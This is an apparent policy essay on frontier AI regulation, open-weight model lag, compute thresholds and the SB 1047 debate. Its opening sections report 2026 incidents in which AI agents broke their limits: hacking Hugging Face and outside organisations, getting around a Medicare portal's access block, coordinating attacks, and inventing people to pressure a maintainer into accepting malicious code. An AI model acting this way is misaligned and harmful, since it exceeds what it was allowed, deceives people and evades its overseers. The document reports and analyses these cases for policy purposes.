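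*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers" and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a by-product of the models trying to solve the test. Two staff of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes agents that used the message board to coordinate a hack over several days.

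OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic had run 141,006 hacking evaluations that should have had no internet connection. In a handful of cases an error gave Claude access, and it attacked outside organisations as if they were part of the test. It stole credentials and a database from one organisation and spread malicious software that took credentials from another. The earliest breach had gone unnoticed since April. Because most of the 141,006 runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, the share of runs with internet access that led to an attack would be more useful than the share of all runs.

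The incident in Australia began on 18 June during a research task, not a hacking test. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines and looked for data on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block. It gained access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, and the government then ordered a review.

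None of these incidents went as far as a loss of control. People eventually stopped the agents, and the known damage was limited. But the agents got around restrictions, worked for long periods without supervision and, at Hugging Face, coordinated with one another, all of which a real loss of control would probably involve.

### Capability and loss of control

Evaluators cannot directly measure the chance of losing control of a model, so they measure things that would make it more likely, such as how long the model can work without help and whether it breaks its limits when it has the chance. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

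AISI obtained some evidence on this by accident. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 occasions, across ten of the runs, when an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

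Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. This pattern fits the view that more capable models are more likely to go beyond their limits, perhaps because they are better at finding ways to do it. But the runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task was impossible without breaking the rules. Mythos 5 and the other models also differ in both training and capability, and this one exercise cannot separate the effects of the two.

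The Hugging Face case has the same problem. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the unreleased model did most of the work in the hack and was more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports the premise that the gravest risks come from the most capable models. But OpenAI had also trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to cooperate more with other agents, and this training may have mattered as much as its general ability. According to Avcioglu, the two models were similar in scale, so a rule based on size alone would have treated them alike.

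A model does not have to be the most capable to cause an incident of this kind. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached a company's systems during a test, and the news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Epoch AI, the earlier Muse Spark failed every run of a demanding hacking test that Mythos Preview passed 29% of the time. The newer version may have been much better, but the case is a reason not to assume that only the top one or two models can carry out such a breach.

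Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Department of Defense, pointed out that Anthropic found its incidents because it started looking for them. Leading developers run the most tests and receive the most scrutiny, so their models may make up a larger share of known incidents than of all incidents.

### Specialised tools and ordinary software

Biological design tools are the most important exception to the premise that the gravest risks come from the most capable models. These tools propose new proteins, molecules or genetic sequences, and can do so very well with much less training compute than a leading general-purpose model. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a five-hundredth of the compute for Grok 4. The drug-discovery program that found 40,000 toxic molecules,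 which Anderljung and colleagues cited in 2023, was not a frontier model either.

A design tool alone is probably less useful to a novice than to an expert. It produces a sequence or a structure, and the user must know what to ask for, judge the answer and then make the molecule in a laboratory. A general-purpose model can explain each of these stages in plain language, although the participants in the 2025 trial still struggled. The two kinds of AI could therefore be more dangerous when combined. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised products make significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses of the general-purpose models in the trial. An agent that could operate such a product would combine the general model's guidance for novices with the specialised tool's accuracy.

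If a general-purpose model and a design tool proved dangerous in combination, it would be hard to say which was responsible. Frontier rules might cover the general-purpose model, but a small laboratory could still publish a better design tool without being subject to them. That gap exists even if frontier models add to the risk.

Most of the serious digital harm to date has also had little to do with frontier AI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches alongside the Medicare incident. A 2022 breach at the mobile operator Optus affected 9.5 million customers, and one at the health insurer Medibank later that year affected about 9.7 million. Both happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A breach at the prescription service MediSecure, disclosed in 2024, exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million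 people and eventually forced the company into administration. The OpenAI agent did far less damage at the Medicare portal than any of these breaches did.

These breaches show how much harm attackers can do with ordinary methods, though even the largest probably falls short of a severe risk as defined here. The danger from a new model is the harm it adds, for instance by letting more people carry out such attacks or by making the attacks faster.

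### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known political objection to focusing regulation on frontier AI. The state legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have required them to be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

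In the veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, while applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. Newsom agreed, however, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

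Support for the prediction about smaller models varies by field. The largest known advances in hacking since 2024 have come from leading general-purpose models, though AISLE's claim suggests that small ones can do part of the work. Newsom's objection is stronger in biology, because specialised tools can have dangerous abilities with little compute.

Even where the objection is right, it is a better reason to widen the law than to veto it. If a small protein-design tool and a large general-purpose model are both dangerous, a legislature can write a rule for each. The Bletchley signatories recognised both dangers when they included some narrow AI in their definition of frontier AI. The warning about false security is stronger, since legislators who had passed one AI safety law might well lose interest in the dangers it left out. They could reduce that risk by stating in the law what it does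 not cover.

thezvi criticised the veto on practical grounds. If a developer builds an unsafe model, a government can tell people not to use it for harm, but it has no way to enforce this on every user, let alone on the model. That is a good reply for criminal misuse. It is less convincing for AI in a known place such as a power station or hospital. There, Newsom was right that the setting matters, since a mediocre model that controls a power grid could cause more harm than a brilliant one that writes advertisements.

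The incidents of 2026 provide a reply to this objection that was unavailable in 2024. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems were being run in an internal test, and the one that did most of the work had never been released. A law that covered only high-risk deployments would probably have missed that model. In 2025 Newsom also signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, does not cover small specialised models but places lighter duties on frontier developers. This suggests that he objected partly to the duties in SB 1047 and not only to its scope.

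### First, most or all

The evidence supports the claim that new severe risks appear first at the frontier, at least for hacking. On many tests, a new leading model has done something that earlier ones could not. The evidence is weaker for loss of control, because the effects of capability are hard to separate from those of training and of the unusual test conditions. In both cases, the evidence concerns abilities that could contribute to a disaster, and none of these models has yet caused mass casualties or very large economic damage. The claim remains unproven for biology. Leading models may be the first to guide a novice through the whole process, but a specialised tool could be the first to design a more dangerous pathogen.

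Whether most severe risk lies at the frontier is much less certain. A model's danger depends on how much it helps each attacker and on how many attackers can use it. Suppose a newer model gives an attacker a 10% chance of crippling a hospital system, but its developer restricts access and only 20 attackers get hold of it. An older model gives a 1% chance, and 1,000 attackers use it. The newer model would lead to two successful attacks on average and the older one to ten, so five-sixths of the harm would come from the less capable model. Real figures of this kind do not exist. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model trails the leaders on hacking by only six to seven months. Many people can therefore soon use abilities that began at the frontier.

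Not all severe risk comes from frontier models. Biological design tools can be dangerous without being general-purpose, older models keep their abilities when better ones appear, and an ordinary system can cause severe harm if it controls something important enough.

Rules for frontier models can be worthwhile even if those models do not account for most of the risk. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, a duty on ten leading developers was worthwhile as long as their models accounted for more than a quarter of the expected harm. Testing the newest models may also be worthwhile because new abilities appear in them first. A developer that finds a new hacking ability before release can give hospitals and software makers a few months to prepare, although the same test would give no warning of a dangerous design tool from a university laboratory.

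## What happens when frontier capabilities reach cheaper models

A few months' warning of a dangerous ability is useful only if the ability takes at least that long to spread. Once an ability spreads, as most eventually do, a rule that applies only to the leading developers no longer controls it. Some critics conclude that frontier rules are futile, or that they would have to expand to cover almost everyone. Whether the critics are right depends on how long the spread takes and what people do in the meantime.

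### Routes from the frontier

Theft would give an attacker the newest model immediately. Open-weight models with similar abilities, which an attacker could get legally, take longer to appear because the developers of the most capable models keep the parameters private, and a rival normally has to catch up first.

A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. If distillation were the main way to catch up, frontier developers could slow the spread of capabilities by blocking customers who seemed to be collecting answers for training.

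Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, probably explains only part of how cheaper models catch up. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks that Moonshot AI did learn from Claude's answers, but attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any open model at the time. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation does not explain how another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has kept pace. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and got every improvement from further training. A regulator who watched only for very large initial training runs would have missed that upgrade.

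Developers also find better training methods, and chip makers sell more computing power per dollar. These changes help even a company that starts without access to anyone else's model.

### The lag of open-weight models

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make similar comparisons with their own sets of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* make the same kind of comparison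 for hacking.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
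| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged leading models in hacking by six to ten months, and the lag has probably shrunk since. But as thezvi points out, leading models now improve faster than they did, so a four-month lag can mean a larger difference in ability than it used to.

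Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test CAISI had written.

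An open-weight model may also gain one part of an ability well before another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which completed it in three of ten, only about three months earlier. But in 41 tasks Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. A criminal who can afford many attempts might accept occasional success, so the shorter lag may be the relevant one for some attacks.

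Anyone can download these models, but few people can run the largest ones at home. According to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best for one graphics processor scores 23 points below. A well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. For someone with a single consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a lag of up to a year is a better guide than the four-month figure.

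Some of the delay is deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. A company that intends to publish a model can still give defenders a head start this way.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

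Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed to reach that capability by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, training a model with the capability takes 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP. This falls to 10^25 FLOP when 3^*t* = 10, after about 2.1 years.

The price of matching a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also estimates that better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together these reduce the cost 3.9-fold a year. The table below starts from $100 million, the 2023 estimate by Anderljung and colleagues for a run of this size. Its last column shows a threshold that rises fivefold a year, which is how fast compute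 for frontier language models has grown, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Years since the capability appeared | Compute it needs (FLOP) | Cost | Fixed threshold | Threshold that moves with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $26 million | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $400,000 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 |

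A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP starts to miss models with this capability almost immediately. If the first such model had used five times that much compute, later models would match it with less compute than the threshold after about 18 months. Meanwhile, more developers cross the threshold as budgets grow, so the law covers more companies while becoming less effective against the danger that prompted it.

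The moving threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it stops covering the capability sooner. After two years, it is more than 200 times the compute needed for the capability. To keep covering the capability, a legislature would have to cut the threshold to a third of its level every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this cannot go on forever, since regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics processor were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

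Real models with similar capabilities can differ in training compute even more than this arithmetic suggests. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index, with about 86 times less compute than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. This pair is extreme, though, because Grok 4 used far more compute than other models with similar scores. Epoch AI also labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. And if Kimi K2.5 was trained on a stronger model's answers, its total leaves out the compute used to train that model.

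The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six times a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers several times a year likely and ten or more possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. A drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take seven months if the requirement fell 60-fold each year, but more than three years if it halved each year.

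The gains may also be smaller for people with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales. A university laboratory may therefore get much less than a threefold gain each year, which would slow the spread of frontier capabilities to small developers.

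Running a model has also become cheaper, which matters more to an attacker who can download one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

### Hanson's argument about scope

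The economist Robin Hanson used falling costs to argue against strong AI regulation in a September 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to people who fear AI systems will escape control and want to begin by regulating a few frontier companies. He estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. The number of countries and organisations that can afford a system of a given power is therefore rising fast.

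A regime tied to a fixed level of danger would have to expand as fast as dangerous capabilities reached cheaper models. It might start by covering specialised chips and large data centres, but ordinary hardware would eventually be enough to build the same systems. Hanson sees no clear line between AI and other software, and expects a regulator to widen its own scope even without technical change. The regulator could end up overseeing most of the world's computing.

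A regime tied to the best systems of the day would instead regulate any given level of power less strictly as better systems appeared. Hanson thinks this might make sense if only the most powerful systems could escape control, perhaps because they would restrain weaker ones. But if the rules slowed the leading developers, more developers would catch up and need regulating too. Hanson also argues that either regime would have to bind so many countries that it would amount to a world government.

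The table supports Hanson's point that a regulator must either keep widening the scope of its rules or stop covering older dangers. How fast the scope would grow is less certain. Hanson's tenfold figure is for the cost of using AI, whereas rules on developers depend on the cost of training it. If training costs fell tenfold a year, a capability that cost $100 million would cost $100,000 after three years. If they fell 3.9-fold a year, that would take about five years.

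Ceasing to regulate dangerous capabilities once they are no longer at the frontier is also riskier for misuse than for loss of control. A newer, stronger AI might help contain an older one that had escaped, but it would not protect a hospital that could not afford it from a criminal using an older model.

A law could avoid part of this dilemma by letting its duties lapse once defences exist, so that the list of regulated capabilities shrinks as well as grows. For example, it could require developers to test whether a model helps people order the DNA of a dangerous virus, then drop that requirement once DNA manufacturers reliably screen their orders.

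Letting rules expire once defences are good enough would work badly for some dangers. New software brings new flaws, so defenders never finish fixing them. A regulator might also be slow to declare defences good enough, because it would take the blame for a mistake. If an ability spreads widely before defences are ready, rules on the original developers no longer contain it, even if those rules remain in force.

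### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort into defences. They make their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which develops an idea from their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands.

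Their main argument against relying on non-proliferation is that it delays the spread of capabilities by only "a few months". The treaty system for nuclear weapons was costly, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Governments that insisted on containing it would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If a technical breakthrough suddenly made training cheap, a country that had counted on containment would have few other defences.

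Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Tools that could find flaws on a scale no human could match were free for anyone to use, and came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar investment in protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They also want checks on orders for DNA and dangerous materials.

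Open-weight models can help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Even distributing fixes has become riskier. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix, attackers can study it before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The older flaw-finding tools are an imperfect precedent because today's models can also do much of the work of exploiting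 a flaw.

Resilience also depends on many more people than a frontier rule does, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate and thousands of organisations have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this kind of policymaking. They argue that this is a reason to improve it, but it is also a reason not to assume that the defences will be ready in time. It is also hard to say what resilience would mean against a system that had escaped human control, because the essay's remedies are mostly for misuse.

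The two approaches are less opposed than the essay's title suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they regard evaluations before release as a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders more time. They object mainly to treating containment as the chief defence. A duty to test leading models and warn the people at risk would fit their view much better than a permanent ban on open-weight models.

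### What a few months can achieve

For hacking, the measurements suggest that defenders have roughly four to seven months after the release of a leading closed model before an open-weight model has similar abilities. They should not count on that much time, because Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 64 days to match a leading model on a general index. The four-to-seven-month estimate starts at release, but Raschka notes that companies may reach a score privately before then. A rule that requires testing during development could therefore give defenders extra warning.

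Suppose hospitals and their suppliers need nine months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and an open-weight model can carry it out five months after the release of the first closed model that can. They would be exposed for four months. If the closed model's developer had to warn them two months before release, their exposure would fall to two months, although the rule would not stop the capability from spreading.

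Restricting a model's release to trusted users might help a little more. Rivals cannot distill a model without access to it, so the restriction could lengthen the lag, though not if rivals catch up mainly through their own research.

The same few months help some defenders much more than others. The maker of a popular browser can fix a flaw and send the update to most users in that time. A power company with decades-old control equipment probably could not replace the equipment that quickly. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the call as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities from malicious users. If so, a frontier rule is useful mainly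 for the information it produces, and only if that information reaches people who can act on it quickly.

Nobody has a comparable estimate of the lag for biological weapons, and AISI cautions that its hacking results do not show the lag for other abilities. A new vaccine or a worldwide system for screening DNA orders could easily take longer than seven months. The case for starting on defences before any model has the ability is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for software, where a warning can still lead to a fix in time.

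## How a law can identify frontier models

Some duties have to begin before training does, such as securing the model against theft and keeping records of training data, which would be hard to reconstruct afterwards. A developer can also warn defenders early about a dangerous ability only if it knows early that the law covers its model. A law with such duties therefore needs a test that developers can apply to a planned model. Lawmakers care most about what a model can do, but developers cannot measure that before the model exists.

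Lawmakers have tried or considered four kinds of test:

| Test | How it works | Example | When the answer is known | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations that training takes | 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act | Before training, as an estimate | Misses efficient models and includes harmless large ones |
| Tested capability | Give the model dangerous or difficult tasks | Part of an early draft of California's SB 1047 | After training | Misses abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
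| Developer size or spending | Look at the company's accounts | A proposed line of $1 billion a year on AI research | Before training | Misses a small firm with a dangerous model |
| Designation | A regulator decides about each model | The European Commission's power under the AI Act | Usually after training | Comes late, and depends on what the regulator knows |

### The arithmetic of training compute

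The number of operations needed to train a language model is usually approximated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

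According to its published figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Only these active parameters count toward training compute. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the result is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

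DeepSeek-V3 is a difficult case for both compute thresholds. DeepSeek trained it further to make R1, a reasoning model that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed among the frontier models of March 2025. Unless that further training tripled the total compute, R1's training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed, and longer in practice. A cloud company could check a customer's figure this way without seeing the model's design or data.

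Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Without these figures, Epoch AI often has to infer training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which would put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Such errors matter more for outside scrutiny than for compliance, because the developer knows the real number.

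### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is easy to calculate, and developers already estimate it in advance because large training runs are expensive. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts compute and keeps the same methods gets a less capable and probably less dangerous model, whereas it might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much weaker. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts most universities and start-ups.

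Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

They therefore want compute to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, such as security against theft. The test results would then determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. The AI Act works partly like this, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk but lets the developer argue otherwise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise opposes using compute to decide whether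 a risky activity may go ahead.

It is acceptable for this kind of filter to include some harmless models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register has little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model below the threshold may never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler leave part of that problem to other rules.

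Executive Order 14110 tried to address one such gap by setting a lower compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure this can work. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many laboratories could cross a threshold low enough to include them. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers know much less about how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

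### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Smaller models often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to cleaner data and better training methods, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

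These comparisons are of parameter counts, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. They still show that size is a poor way to rank models. This is a weaker objection to Heim and Koessler's proposal, which uses compute only to choose which models to test. They criticize Hooker for overlooking this function. But compute also fails as a filter if too many dangerous models are below the threshold.

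Hooker's complaint about the numbers themselves is harder to answer, because no government that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explained why it had not chosen a higher or lower figure. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, grow with model size but appear in models far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler describe a choice between targeting models beyond the current frontier, at it, or just behind it. In 2024 the American threshold was beyond the frontier and the European one was at it. This explains which models each threshold was meant to cover, but not why danger should begin at that level.

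Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a developer planning a model in January could not know where it would rank among that year's releases, so the regulator would have to use the previous year's figures. Like any relative definition of the frontier, a percentile would also stop covering older models.

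### Reasoning at run time

Both thresholds date from a period when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models weakened the link between the amount of pretraining and a model's capability because they give better answers when they have more time to work on a problem.

A training threshold misses this because reasoning for longer adds nothing to a model's training compute. A finished model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so the model with 37 billion active parameters would use 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 7.4 × 10^15 to write 100,000. The longer attempt might solve a problem that the shorter one could not. The same is true of generating many answers and keeping the best, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)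 also lists among the techniques that change a model's risk without more training.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini. Released in September 2024, the model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Epoch AI thinks both mini models were probably below even the EU's lower threshold for training compute.

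Reasoning models also make it harder to say what counts as training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later stages typically added only about 1% to total compute and developers repeat them many times. A recital in the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data production. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10% to 20% of total compute, and many expected that share to rise. Counting only pretraining is therefore harder to defend now, and it would miss upgrades such as GLM-5.3.

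Counting all compute raises other questions, such as whether to include work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a more efficient successor designed by a regulated model inherits any of that model's compute. A model that keeps learning in use might cross the threshold months after release. Regulators could answer all of these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect American states to answer them differently, so a model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to prefer whichever counting method kept their models below the threshold.

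In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers what would happen if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models, as reports at the time suggested. More companies could catch up with the leaders, and regulators would lose the short list of developers that made narrow rules practical. Total training compute has kept growing since then, though some of the growth may have gone into stages after pretraining. Caputo suggests watching other inputs, including run-time compute and data. For instance, a plan to train on sensitive biological data could trigger testing regardless of the model's size, and the developer would know in advance.

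### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and another 22 models were too close to the threshold or too poorly documented to classify. Three of the 33 are video generators, which are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, so a rule for companies would have had far fewer subjects than a rule for models.

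*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. It projects the world's AI computing power, estimates how much will go into training, and divides that among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record on a test.

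| Line | Public models in 2025 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 (Epoch AI, mid-2025) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (Kumar and Manning, April) | About 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80 (Epoch AI) |
| 10^26 FLOP | As above | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 FLOP | As above | More than 200 by the start of 2030 (Epoch AI) |

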